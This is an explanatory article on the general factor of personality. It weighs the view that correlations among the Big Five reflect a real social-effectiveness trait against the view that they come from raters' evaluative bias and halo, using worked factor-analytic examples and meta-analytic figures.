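# The general factor of personality: real trait or product of evaluation?

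## Correlated traits and the factor above the Big Five

The general factor of personality is a single dimension that psychologists extract from the correlations among broad personality traits. People who score high on it are rated on questionnaires as friendly, diligent, calm, sociable and open-minded, and people who score low are rated as the opposite. In most large sets of personality ratings, the desirable traits correlate positively, weakly to moderately, and standard software can extract one factor from such correlations. Few people dispute this, but psychologists disagree about what produces the correlations. Some hold that the factor is a disposition that people have in different amounts. Others attribute it to the way people judge themselves and one another, or to the way psychologists build their scales and models.

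### Five traits and the ratings behind them

Most of this research starts from the Big Five, five broad traits that psychologists arrived at by sorting the words people use to describe each other. Researchers measure each trait with a scale of several short statements, or items, and the typical ones quoted here come from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection. Extraversion covers sociability and energy ("I am the life of the party"), agreeableness covers warmth and cooperation ("I sympathize with others' feelings"), and conscientiousness covers order and diligence ("I am always prepared"). Openness to experience covers imagination and intellectual curiosity ("I have a vivid imagination"). Neuroticism covers proneness to worry and low mood ("I get stressed out easily"). It is the only one of the five whose high end is undesirable, so researchers who study the general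 factor often reverse it and call it emotional stability.

In a self-rating, people mark how well each statement describes them, usually from 1 to 5. In an informant rating, a friend, spouse, colleague or teacher rates them instead. Self-raters know things about themselves that no informant can see, but they also have an image to protect. Informants see only part of the person's life and may like or dislike the person. In both cases one rater normally fills in all five scales, so anything peculiar to that rater can affect all five scores.

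One such peculiarity is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content (or, in some people, to disagree with them). Questionnaire designers have long guarded against it, usually with reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait. "I leave my belongings around" is a reverse-keyed item for conscientiousness. Someone who marks 5 for everything gets a 5 on the item about always being prepared and, after reversal, a 1 on the item about belongings, which average to an uninformative 3. In any case, acquiescence is unlikely to explain all of the general factor. If every item were worded in the direction of its trait's name, habitual agreement would raise neuroticism scores along with the other four, whereas in the general factor neuroticism goes down as the others go up.

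Reverse keying does not correct for social desirability, which is how favourably people judge anyone to whom a statement applies. Most people think well of someone who is always prepared and less well of someone who leaves things lying about. Respondents who want to look good, or who sincerely overrate themselves, will agree that they are always prepared and deny that they leave things lying about, and both answers raise their conscientiousness score. They will also choose the favourable answers on the other four scales, so all five scores rise together.

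One way to check for this is to give people a separate scale meant to detect desirable responding and then remove its influence statistically. In one dataset reported in Musek's *The General Factor of Personality* (2017), this lowered the average correlation among the Big Five, with neuroticism reversed, only from about .23 to .20. Musek counts this against the idea that the factor is a response bias, and adds that social desirability scores probably reflect real conduct more than a style of answering. The second argument undermines the first, because if the scores reflect real conduct, removing their influence removes some of the personality and doesn't test for bias. Even if the scores do reflect bias, the calculation removes only as much of it as that particular scale detects.

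### What extracting a factor involves

Factor analysis explains many correlations by a few unobserved variables. Revelle (2024) traces it to two papers that Charles Spearman published in 1904. In the simplest case there is one such variable, the factor. Each person's standing on a trait is then their standing on the factor multiplied by a fixed number, called the trait's loading, plus a remainder unique to that trait. With standardised scores, the loading is the correlation between the trait and the factor. If the remainders are also uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between two traits is the product of their loadings.

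Now suppose that all five traits, each scored toward its desirable end, correlate .30 with one another. The product of any two loadings must then be .30, so if the loadings are equal, each is the square root of .30, or about .55. The square of a trait's loading is the share of its variance (the spread of people's scores) that the factor accounts for, in this case 30 per cent.

Many researchers have used a related technique, principal component analysis, which gives a higher figure and so makes the general factor look stronger. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the total variance as possible. Each standardised trait has a variance of 1, so the total is 5. When all the correlations are .30, the best weights are equal. The plain sum of the five scores has a variance of 5 plus 20 times .30 (each trait correlates with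 four others), which is 11. Rescaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 divides this variance by 5, leaving 2.2, or 1 + 4(.30). This is the component's eigenvalue, and it is 44 per cent of the total variance.

The same correlations yield a factor that accounts for 30 per cent of the variance and a component that accounts for 44 per cent, because the component also includes variance specific to single traits. Even if the traits did not correlate at all, the first component would have an eigenvalue of 1 and account for 20 per cent, since each trait contributes a fifth of the total variance. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, defend the general factor and find that most methods of extracting it agree closely, but they make an exception of principal components because these include trait-specific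 variance.

A large first component need not be general. Revelle and Wilt (2012), in *On when a factor is a general factor*, define a general factor as something present in every measure, and compare it to the faint background radiation that radio astronomers detect from every part of the sky. They point out that when the variables all correlate positively, the size of the first eigenvalue reflects only the average correlation. Suppose agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability correlate .75 with each other, extraversion and openness also correlate .75, and the two clusters are uncorrelated. The average over all ten pairs is still .30. The first component now accounts for 50 per cent of the variance, more than before, although nothing is common to all five traits.

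An analyst who looked at the loadings would notice this, because extraversion and openness would have none on that component. Van der Linden and colleagues give roughly this reply to such examples. In real data, the first factor usually has loadings on all five traits, all in the desirable direction, so the mathematical possibility does not describe what researchers find. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the correlations are spread across the five traits and leaves open whether they have a single cause.

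The earlier example of five traits that all correlate .30 shows why. Suppose that ten influences, such as a temperament or a habit of upbringing, each affect a different set of three traits. There are exactly ten such sets, so each trait is affected by six of these influences. Suppose also that each trait has four more influences that affect it alone, and that all the influences are independent and equally strong. Any two traits then share three of their ten influences, so they correlate .30. Factor analysis will find one factor with five equal loadings of .55, although no influence affects all five traits.

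The same result appears if the five traits are unrelated in the people themselves but 30 per cent of the variance in every score comes from how much the rater likes the person. The correlations are again all .30 and the loadings all .55. Because the correlations are identical in all these cases, factor analysis cannot distinguish a single disposition from many overlapping causes or from the rater's liking for the person. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that statistical factors are not explanations in themselves and that researchers still have to establish their nature.

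### From Darwin to the Big One

Supporters of the general factor trace the idea to the nineteenth century. In 2008 the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton and two colleagues presented their account as growing out of Darwin, who wrote in 1871 that natural selection had favoured courage, sympathy and faithfulness in human beings over selfishness and contentiousness. The earliest study that Van der Linden and colleagues cite as having reported a general factor is Francis Galton's, from 1887. "Reported" overstates what Galton did, since he was writing seventeen years before Spearman introduced factor analysis. Darwin was not measuring individual differences. Both men offer the idea that good qualities occur together, which is much older than either of them. The first factor-analytic forerunner is Edward Webb's study of 1915, which extracted a broad factor from ratings of character.

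Later researchers repeatedly found a good-versus-bad dimension and often attributed it to language. Charles Osgood found in the 1950s that when people rate almost any concept on pairs of opposed adjectives, the largest factor separates good from bad. Lewis Goldberg and Gerard Saucier, who did much of the work on the Big Five as a structure in trait words, suggested a similar explanation for personality. As Musek summarises it, an evaluation factor results from the meaning of the items.

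For some time, textbooks presented the Big Five as independent, which seemed to rule out any factor above them. Replication Index's *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019) traces the belief in independence to principal component analysis, the main method researchers used to find the Big Five. This method makes its components uncorrelated by construction. But a scale score is only the sum of a person's answers to a set of items, so five such scores need not be independent, and in practice they correlate. In 1997 John Digman used those correlations to propose two broader factors, which later authors named Stability and Plasticity.

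In 2007 Musek arranged personality as a pyramid, with narrow traits at the bottom, then the Big Five, then Digman's two factors, and at the top a general factor that he also called the Big One. By his own account, the study used three samples and three different measures of the Big Five, and it was the first to focus wholly on a general factor and to use the name "general factor of personality". In a passage quoted in The Psychologist, he wrote that the factor "unifies positive aspects of conformity (stability) and non-conformity (plasticity)". He has since described it as the scientific counterpart of the everyday contrast between a good person and a difficult one. Those who think the factor is a real trait and those who think it is a product of evaluation could both accept that description, because everybody already judges people by this contrast, and a rater's bias would look the same.

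Rushton and Paul Irwing then made the idea widely known. In 2008 they reanalysed two existing sets of Big Five correlations, one from Digman's 14 samples (4,496 people) and one from four commercial and public inventories. They and their colleagues then published a series of papers on other questionnaires, and they relied on a comparison with general intelligence, or g. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, so people who do well with words also tend to do well with numbers and shapes. Spearman had explained this by a general ability. Rushton and his colleagues proposed that personality has a similar general factor at its top, and that evolution had favoured high levels of it.

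Van der Linden and colleagues still draw on the comparison with g. They recall that early critics called g a statistical artefact too and doubted that different sets of tests would produce the same factor, and that later research answered them. They think the general factor of personality is following the same course, and cite an average correlation of .60 between general factors taken from different personality questionnaires. That is respectable, given that extraversion scales from different questionnaires correlate between .40 and .80. But much of this work has the same people rate themselves on both questionnaires, and people who flatter themselves on one will presumably do so on the other.

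William Revelle and Joshua Wilt objected that g can account for 80 or 90 per cent of the variance in the abilities beneath it, while the general factor of personality accounts for far less of the variance in traits. Van der Linden and colleagues, who put the usual range for the personality factor at 20 to 60 per cent, answer that g is one of the strongest factors in social science and an unreasonable standard. They and Musek also point out that developers of Big Five questionnaires favoured items that kept the five scales apart, so the remaining correlations understate the real ones. This is probably right, but it supports the critics just as much, because the discarded items would have included many that belong to two traits at once, and critics regard such items as a source of the factor.

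Apart from size, there is a difference in measurement, because a high score on a mental test reflects how well someone answered questions that have right answers, whereas a high score on agreeableness reflects somebody's opinion.

### How large the factor is

The best single estimate of the correlations among the Big Five comes from *The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010), a meta-analysis of 212 samples and 144,117 people. The samples ranged from 39 to 21,105 people, with a median of about 234. The table gives the ten average correlations, with neuroticism reversed. The values below the diagonal are as observed. Those above it are corrected for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of scores, both of which tend to shrink a correlation.

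| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | – | .20 | .43 | .21 | .17 |
| Conscientiousness | .14 | – | .29 | .43 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .31 | .21 | – | .26 | .36 |
| Agreeableness | .14 | .31 | .18 | – | .36 |
| Emotional stability | .12 | .32 | .26 | .26 | – |

All ten correlations are positive. The observed values average .225 and the corrected ones .314, which is close to the .30 used in the worked example. If the observed correlations are treated as equal, each trait has a loading of about .47, and the factor accounts for about 22 per cent of the variance in the five traits. A principal component calculated from the same numbers would account for 38 per cent, so anyone comparing published figures for the factor's strength needs to know which of the two the researchers calculated.

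Agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability correlate about .30 with each other, as do extraversion and openness, but the six correlations between these two groups average only .175. The groups are Digman's two factors, and the case for a single factor above them depends on those six weaker correlations. The correlations also vary from study to study. For each pair of traits, the meta-analysis gives a range that should contain 80 per cent of the true correlations across different settings. That range runs from −.06 to .46 for openness with conscientiousness and also includes zero for openness with emotional stability, which makes openness the trait with the least secure place in the general factor.

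Another measure of the factor's strength is omega hierarchical, the proportion of variance in people's total scores across the five traits that the general factor accounts for. It excludes variance that only a few of the traits share. Revelle and Wilt give as a basic rule that at least half the variance of any test should come from its general factor. Musek's *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017) calculated the coefficient for 21 datasets (GFP is the usual abbreviation for the general factor of personality). For the correlations from the 2010 meta-analysis, it was .52 or .47, depending on whether the analyst first sorts the traits into three groups or two.

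In other datasets the number of groups matters far more. For 2,448 people who had answered 50 items from the International Personality Item Pool, the coefficient was .40 with three groups and .07 with two. Musek emphasises the three-group values, most of which exceed .50, and concludes that the factor is substantial. Three groups are the default in the software he used, but they are an odd choice for five traits, since at least one group must consist of a single trait. With two groups, most of the 21 values fall below .50. Digman's samples, from which Rushton and Irwing had argued for the factor, give .33 with three groups and .23 with two, among the lowest in the collection. Half of those samples consist of ratings by teachers or peers, which may help explain the low values.

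The desirable traits correlate a little over .20 as measured and perhaps .30 after correction. Among 144,117 people, correlations of this size are too large to attribute to chance, but most of the differences between people are still in the separate traits.

### Four explanations, and what "real" could mean

Psychologists have offered four main explanations of these correlations:

- People differ in social effectiveness, meaning the knowledge, motive and skill to behave in ways that reach social goals, and those who have more of it behave better on all five traits.
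- Raters have an overall opinion of the person they describe, whether a friend or themselves, and that opinion colours every answer.
- There are two broad traits, Stability and Plasticity, and the single factor above them is a by-product of whatever makes ratings of the two correlate.
- The five scales overlap because some narrow traits belong to two of them at once, and the statistical models then turn this overlap into a general factor or exaggerate a weak one.

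These explanations can all be partly true. In a correlation of .25, .10 might come from the rater's opinion, .10 from overlapping items and the rest from something in the person. Much of the research is an attempt to separate these sources.

People who ask whether the factor is real may also mean different things by "real". In the most demanding sense, a real factor is a common cause of all five traits. It would be something about a person, perhaps a skill or a feature of the nervous system, and a change in it would change all five traits together. Rushton claimed this, and so do van der Linden and colleagues when they say they would favour a model in which a general factor causes the traits to correlate.

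A factor can be real in a weaker sense, as a useful summary. A price index does not cause the price of bread, but people can learn something true about an economy from it, and for some purposes it is all they need. The general factor would be useful in that way if one score predicted how people fare at work or among friends about as well as five scores do, whatever caused the factor. The ten overlapping influences in the earlier example would produce a good summary of this kind.

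Finally, the factor could be a pattern only in descriptions. It would then appear reliably whenever people rate people, and it would carry information about the raters or the words available to them, but it would disappear if researchers could measure behavior without relying on anyone's opinion. Evidence that the factor predicts something outside the questionnaire, such as sales or arrests, counts against this reading in its pure form. It is much weaker evidence for a common cause, because a summary of several unrelated good qualities would predict the same things.

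## The view that the factor is real social effectiveness

Dimitri van der Linden and Curtis Dunkel, who have produced much of the recent work in favour of the general factor, think the five traits are correlated because people differ in social effectiveness. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Petrides (2016) review the literature in *The General Factor of Personality (GFP) as social effectiveness* and conclude that the factor most plausibly reflects a real trait of this kind.

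### How one skill could raise five scores

Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, explain the mechanism with a thought experiment. They assume people differ in emotional intelligence, which they define as knowledge of emotional and social processes plus the ability and motivation to act on it. People who have a lot of it tend to stay calm and read others well, so they score higher on emotional stability, agreeableness and extraversion. Others consider them reliable, which is a part of conscientiousness. They are also not overly rigid, which raises their openness scores. All five traits will therefore correlate in a large sample.

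On this view, effective people can still be anxious or unkind by temperament. Two people may have the same biological tendency to anxiety, but the one who manages it better will get a lower neuroticism score. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu apply the same reasoning to anger, inactivity, impulsiveness and rigidity. An earlier paper by van der Linden and colleagues gives the example of an employee who is angry with the boss but expresses it in an acceptable way. A colleague who rates the employee's agreeableness will see mostly the restraint. Each trait score therefore reflects both a temperament, which may be unrelated to the other temperaments, and a capacity to regulate them all.

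On this view, the specific traits are not redundant. Some people are friendly but slightly lazy, and others are sociable but emotionally unstable. The theory is only that something pushes all five scores in the same direction, and the 2021 review calls it a misconception that its supporters want to reduce personality to one score.

This view is attractive mainly because it is simple. People with low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits tend to have better job performance, fewer psychiatric problems, higher self-esteem and less burnout. A single general factor could account for all of these associations, whereas if the traits are independent, each trait's link to each outcome needs a separate explanation.

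It is easy to see how self-control and tact would make someone calmer and more agreeable, but harder to see how they would give anyone a vivid imagination, a typical item for openness, or make people tidy when they are alone. Flexibility is only a part of openness, the trait least securely tied to the general factor.

People who score high on the factor need not be morally good. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that people can use social knowledge and skill to keep friends or to deceive and corrupt others. Their reading differs from Musek's, which contrasts a good person with a difficult one, because a capable fraudster could be high in social effectiveness.

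### Flattering answers from honest people

People who score high on the general factor also tend to score high on scales of desirable responding. The social effectiveness theory predicts this, though critics take it as a sign of bias. Socially effective people do more of what others value in most of the areas that a personality questionnaire covers, so they can truthfully agree with more flattering statements. On this view, which Musek shares, a high desirability score is a consequence of the trait rather than an error. In *The General Factor of Personality and daily social experiences*, Pelt, van der Linden and colleagues add that impression management seems to be a stable trait related to self-control around other people, citing work by Uziel.

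The argument is a good one, but it makes the theory hard to test with questionnaires. A vain person and a socially effective person will give much the same answers, so researchers need evidence other than self-reports to tell them apart.

Dunkel and van der Linden (2014), in *Evidence for the general factor of personality as social-effectiveness*, made what they regarded as the first direct test of this view. They gave people several personality measures, extracted a general factor from each, and combined these factors into one score. They combined measures of social effectiveness into another. After they controlled for desirable responding, the two scores still shared over 50 per cent of their variance, a correlation above .70. This is a strong result, although, as in Musek's calculation, the control removes only the bias that the desirability scales detect.

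In a later study, *Self-report based General Factor of Personality*, Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues (2016) used raters to measure social effectiveness. They then used it to predict the self-reported general factor alongside two rival predictors, desirable responding and positive self-evaluation. All three contributed, and social effectiveness often explained the most. Dunkel and colleagues concluded that differences in the self-reported general factor have at least three interrelated facets. This is an important concession from the theory's main supporters, because it means a person's score on the general factor is partly a measure of self-flattery, even if social effectiveness contributes the most.

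Interviewers' impressions also support this view, but more weakly. Dunkel, Nedelec and Van der Linden (2015) used interviewers' ratings from a large American study that interviewed the same people four times between adolescence and adulthood. The ratings had small but reliable associations with participants' later descriptions of their own personalities, mainly through the general factor. These associations remained after the researchers controlled for how candid each person had seemed.

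Pelt and colleagues looked at daily life instead, using data from a German study in which 1,223 people, 86 per cent of them women, completed a personality questionnaire and then kept a diary for up to 30 days. The general factor correlated .33 with the quality of participants' relationships and .45 with the impressions they thought they had made on others, but only −.08 with conflicts. All three measures were self-reported. Whether a conflict took place is the most factual of them, and it had by far the weakest relation to the factor. The theory also predicts that effective people will cope better with the conflicts they do have, and the study found a tiny effect in that direction. Self-esteem was .21 points lower on average on days with a conflict, and this difference was .03 points smaller for each standard deviation higher that a person scored on the general factor.

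### Emotional intelligence, by questionnaire and by test

If social effectiveness is a skill, people who have more of it should do better on tests of emotional skill. Researchers measure emotional intelligence in two ways. Trait emotional intelligence is how well people think they deal with emotions, as reported on a questionnaire. Ability emotional intelligence is how well they perform on a test, usually the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, a computerised series of questions about emotions. The two are only weakly related. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) cites a meta-analytic correlation of .26 between them.

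In a 2017 meta-analysis, van der Linden and colleagues combined 142 sets of correlations between emotional intelligence and the Big Five, from 36,268 people, with the Big Five correlations from the 2010 meta-analysis. From these they estimated that the general factor correlates .86 with emotional intelligence when it is measured by questionnaire and .28 when it is measured by ability test.

The results also differ between questionnaires. For the Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire, the model at first failed because the estimated relation with the general factor exceeded 1, and it worked only when the researchers treated the questionnaire and the general factor as the same thing. (K. V. Petrides, a co-author of the study, receives royalties from the questionnaire's commercial use.) For the Wong and Law scale, which is mainly about understanding and regulating emotions, the correlation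 was .56. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the scale's narrow content. But according to the theory, understanding and regulating emotions is what produces the general factor, so a scale devoted to it should correlate with the factor at least as strongly as a broad one. The broad questionnaire probably correlates more strongly because it overlaps more with the Big Five.

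The table gives the correlations for each trait from the same meta-analysis, corrected for measurement error and with neuroticism reversed.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | .34 | .41 | .41 | .36 | .48 |
| Ability tests | .18 | .11 | .06 | .20 | .11 |

These figures allow a rough check of whether emotional intelligence can explain the general factor. If two traits correlate only because both depend on emotional intelligence, their correlation should equal the product of their correlations with it. Across the ten pairs of Big Five traits, the average corrected correlation is .31. The products average .16, about half of that, when emotional intelligence is measured by questionnaire, and .02 when it is measured by ability test. So the skill that the ability tests measure explains almost none of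 the general factor by itself.

Supporters can reply that the tests are poor. Van der Linden and colleagues list several complaints, including that scores depend on vocabulary and on stereotyped judgements. The tests also leave out motivation, which is part of the definition of social effectiveness. Both points are fair, and a better test might give a higher figure. However, dependence on vocabulary could also have inflated the .28. Ability emotional intelligence correlates about .25 with general intelligence, and general intelligence correlates with openness, so some of the link between the tests and the general factor may have nothing to do with social skill. The meta-analysis had no intelligence scores to check this. Extraversion is more strongly related to the general factor than openness is, yet openness has one of the higher correlations with the tests and extraversion the lowest, which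 hints that intelligence contributes to the link.

A more obvious objection to the questionnaire result is that the same person usually describes both their personality and their emotional skills, in similar words. The 2026 paper also notes that meta-analyses have repeatedly found a positive correlation between emotional intelligence and narcissism. One proposed explanation is that emotional intelligence has a dark side, but a simpler one, at least for the questionnaires, is that narcissists rate themselves highly. Evidence from twins doesn't settle the matter either. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Trait Emotional Intelligence* (2017) puts the heritability of the general factor at 53 per cent and that of trait emotional intelligence at 45 per cent, but a tendency to think well of oneself could be heritable too.

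Van der Linden and colleagues argue that trait emotional intelligence and the general factor are nearly identical, so anyone who accepts the first as real must accept the second. They add that the reverse also holds, so anyone who doubts one has equal reason to doubt the other.

### Ego-resiliency

The American psychologist Jack Block had a similar idea decades earlier. Many of his colleagues thought that the largest factor in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire, reflected a tendency to give socially desirable answers. Block thought it reflected ego-resiliency, the ability to adjust one's self-control to the situation. A resilient person is restrained at a funeral and relaxed at a party, while less resilient people are too impulsive or too stiff to adjust. Block argued that people who lack this flexibility find more of life upsetting, so their descriptions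 of themselves as anxious and maladjusted are accurate.

Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues (2021) suggest in *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* that ego-resiliency may be a better name for the general factor than social effectiveness. Ego-resiliency is broader because it includes control of one's own thoughts, such as narrowing attention to concentrate. They combined the 2010 correlations among the Big Five with an existing meta-analysis of resilience and estimated that the general factor correlates .93 with resilience. Most of the studies used self-reports for both, and Dunkel and colleagues say the true figure may be significantly lower.

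In their second study, other people judged the resiliency, which avoids this problem. The study used records that Block and his wife, Jeanne Block, had collected on 157 children from the age of three or four. At six ages up to 23, teachers, examiners or interviewers sorted a set of descriptive statements by how well each fitted the person, and researchers scored the result by its similarity to an expert description of a resilient person. At 23, the participants described their own personalities on three measures. The stable part of the observers' judgements correlated .85 with the general factor from the self-descriptions, or .66 when the judgements made at 23 were left out. Both figures estimate the correlation without measurement error and come from a small sample, with 95 per cent intervals of .52 to 1.00 and .38 to .94. The uncorrected correlations were between .35 and .52 for judgements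 made at 23, and .21, .03 and .00 for judgements made at three or four.

This is better evidence than the .93, because people who only flattered themselves would not have impressed observers years earlier. It is weaker evidence that the general factor is flexibility in particular. For adults, the most typical statements in the expert portrait include descriptions of warmth, social poise, productivity and calmness. These are close to agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability, so in rating flexibility, the observers were rating something very like the general factor.

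### Evolution and other animals

The psychologist A. J. Figueredo and his colleagues, and later Rushton, proposed an evolutionary explanation for such a trait. In the simplest version, people who behave in ways others approve of gain good reputations, so others choose them as partners, colleagues and leaders. Over many generations this would favour the whole set of desirable traits. Supporters point to the Tsimane of Bolivia, among whom men with higher scores have more children. But if selection always favours high scorers, it is unclear why people still differ so much. Dunkel and colleagues suggest that new harmful mutations keep replacing those that selection removes.

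Figueredo's other argument comes from life history theory, the branch of biology that studies how organisms divide limited time and energy between growth, survival, mating and care of the young. Animals with a fast strategy reproduce early and must be bold and aggressive to compete, while those with a slow strategy delay reproduction and must be cautious and sociable to live long enough to benefit. In *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP*, Hengartner, van der Linden and Dunkel (2017) identify the slow profile with a high score on the general factor and the fast profile with a low one.

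The two evolutionary explanations fit together poorly. In the first, low scorers carry more harmful mutations, while in the second they follow a different strategy that works well in some environments. Hengartner and colleagues accept that both strategies have advantages and that the theory still has to explain what low scorers gain. The slow profile also doesn't quite match the general factor. Cautious, docile animals resemble people high in agreeableness and self-control, but human high scorers are also outgoing and open to new experience, which seems closer to boldness.

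Critics also doubt that life history theory applies to differences between individuals. Much of its support comes from comparisons between species, and a pattern across species may not hold within one. Trade-offs can also disappear when individuals have unequal resources, just as people with large incomes can spend more on both holidays and pensions. The human evidence is also limited. Hengartner and colleagues acknowledge that every study linking the general factor to life history strategy in people had measured the strategy by self-report, and they recommend objective measures such as age at first reproduction.

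A general factor in other species would be valuable evidence that the factor is real, because animals do not fill in questionnaires and so cannot inflate their own scores. Hengartner and colleagues cite studies of several species in which boldness and aggression go with a faster life history. However, these studies cover a narrower set of behaviours than the Big Five, and results among our closer relatives are mixed. Weiss and colleagues found no general factor in chimpanzees, orang-utans or rhesus macaques. Hengartner and colleagues object that this analysis left out the narrower traits and individual items. They also cite a chimpanzee study by Latzman and colleagues, which found two broad factors similar to two that usually load on a general factor in humans. From this, Hengartner and colleagues infer only that chimpanzees might have a general factor too.

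## The view that the factor is raters' evaluation of a person

On the evaluative view, unrelated traits correlate on questionnaires because a rater's overall opinion of a person influences every answer. The general factor would then measure how much raters like the person or, in self-reports, how much people like themselves.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described the problem in 1920. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles, one evaluator's ratings of almost 140 trainees' intelligence correlated about equally with that evaluator's ratings of their physique, leadership and character, although intelligence should be more closely related to leadership than to physique. Thorndike concluded that a general impression of each trainee had influenced all the ratings. Psychologists now call this the halo effect.

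### How an overall opinion makes traits correlate

Opinions can only have this effect if some items are more flattering than others. Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015) credit Edwards with introducing, in 1953, the idea that personality items differ systematically in how positive or negative an evaluation they imply. Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, attribute desirable responding to an interaction between an item's evaluative content and the rater's motive to enhance. In the simplest model, the two multiply:

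rating = trait + (desirability of the item × rater's evaluation of the person) + error

For two items, this gives X₁ = T₁ + d₁H + e₁ and X₂ = T₂ + d₂H + e₂, where H is the rater's evaluation. Suppose the traits T₁ and T₂ are unrelated to each other and to H, and the errors e₁ and e₂ are random. Multiplying the two expressions gives nine products. If every quantity is measured from its average, all the products except d₁H × d₂H average zero across people, because they pair unrelated things. If the ratings and H are also standardised, the correlation between the items is therefore d₁ × d₂.

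For example, if "I am always prepared" and "I sympathize with others' feelings" each have a desirability of .5, and "I get stressed out easily" has a desirability of −.4, then preparedness and sympathy will correlate .25, and each will correlate −.20 with stress. Once researchers reverse-score the stress item, all three correlations are positive. An item that nobody considers good or bad has a desirability of zero and correlates with none of them.

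A real disposition could produce the same correlations, but a second rater can help distinguish it from evaluation. If the two raters' evaluations correlate at r, one rater's score for preparedness and the other's score for sympathy will correlate at d₁ × d₂ × r. This is zero when the raters' evaluations are unrelated, whereas a disposition that both raters could see would keep the correlation above zero.

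Ulrich Schimmack, the psychologist who runs Replication Index, fitted a model of this kind to online answers to 100 items from the International Personality Item Pool. It had five independent traits, a factor for acquiescence and an evaluative factor that affected nearly every item. The five scale scores had loadings of .36 to .41 on the evaluative factor (negative for neuroticism). Ignoring sign, the products of pairs of these loadings average about .15 and the actual correlations among the scales average .17, so evaluation could account for most of the correlation. However, Schimmack estimated the factor from the same self-ratings it is meant to explain, so the fit shows only that evaluation would be a sufficient explanation.

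He found a more telling pattern in the answers that 857 people from Oregon gave to the NEO-PI-R, a commercial questionnaire that divides each of the Big Five into six narrower traits. He reports on Replication Index that competence loaded .66 on the evaluative factor and depression −.69, while excitement-seeking and compliance loaded close to zero. This pattern is what we would expect if the factor reflects desirability, although nobody had rated how desirable the narrower traits were. Robert McCrae, one of the questionnaire's authors, has suggested that evaluation might inflate correlations among the narrower traits by about .10. That may be a fair average, but the loadings for competence and depression imply a correlation of −.46 between those two traits.

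Modesty had a loading of −.33, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the model. Most people consider modesty a virtue, so a high opinion of someone should raise their modesty rating. The negative loading makes more sense if the factor reflects inflated self-regard, because people who overrate themselves are unlikely to describe themselves as modest.

### Halo, self-regard and impression management

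H stands for halo when people rate someone else. When they rate themselves, it may be a sincere but inflated opinion of themselves or impression management, in which they knowingly present themselves as better than they are. The table shows what researchers would expect in each case.

| | If answers are anonymous | If informants rate the same person | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo toward another person | Little change | Each informant's ratings depend on how much that informant likes the person | Lasts as long as the liking does |
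| Inflated self-regard | Little change, because people believe their answers | Informants who know the person well do not share it | Stable, because self-regard is stable |
| Impression management | The factor weakens | Informants have no reason to repeat the exaggeration | Changes with what people stand to gain |

The predictions about informants have exceptions. People usually choose their own informants and tend to choose friends who like them. Confident people may also impress those who have just met them. Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that others valued self-enhancers more at first meeting but not after long acquaintance. So raters can agree to some extent even when all of them are wrong.

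Stability over time is only a partial test of whether the general factor is a real trait. It counts against impression management that varies with the occasion, such as a job application, but a person who has an inflated self-image at 30 may well still have it at 40. A general factor that stays the same for ten years could be either social effectiveness or a lasting good opinion of oneself.

### The halo-alpha-beta model

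Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, combined Thorndike's halo with the two broad factors that Digman had proposed. They kept Digman's names for these, alpha (Stability) and beta (Plasticity). Halo affects all five traits, and the three factors are unrelated to each other. If each factor has equal loadings on the traits it affects, the model is:

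- emotional stability, agreeableness or conscientiousness = (h × halo) + (a × alpha) + remainder
- extraversion or openness = (h × halo) + (b × beta) + remainder

The correlation between two traits from different groups is then h², because they share only halo. The correlation is h² + a² between two alpha traits and h² + b² between extraversion and openness. In the 2010 meta-analysis, the observed correlations between the groups averaged .175, which makes h about .42. The correlations within the groups were about .30, which makes a about .35 and b about .37. So in this model, the correlations between the groups, on which the case for a single factor depends, come entirely from halo.

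The model would fit just as well if the factor called halo were a real disposition, so Anusic and colleagues needed evidence from more than one rater. In Study 1, they ran four multitrait-multimethod analyses, in which several people rated the same person on the same traits. Raters agreed moderately on alpha and beta, but halo was mainly unique to each rater. (Replication Index cites Colin DeYoung's 2006 multi-rater study for the same finding.) This is the strongest evidence for the evaluative view, because a disposition that affects how people treat others should be visible to more than one rater.

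Still, the part of a rating that is unique to one rater may reflect private knowledge rather than bias. Study 2 therefore compared the halo factor in self-ratings with a validated measure of evaluative bias, and the two were highly correlated. In such measures, people answer questions about desirable qualities that are largely unrelated. Researchers have used attractiveness, intelligence, fitness and broad knowledge, according to Replication Index.

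Kim and Sasaki (2024), in *Toward an explanation of cultural differences in subjective well-being*, ran a similar check on 225 Canadian students. They asked the students to predict how well they would do on an intelligence test, a standing long jump, a geography test and a trivia quiz, and how attractive others would find a picture of their face. Few people are outstanding at all five, so those who expect to be are probably overrating themselves. The estimated link between these expectations and the halo factor was .30, with a 95 per cent interval of .17 to .44. This link is hard to explain as a social skill, because social effectiveness does not help anyone jump further. But the link is modest, and because the students only predicted their performance, some of the confident ones may have been right.

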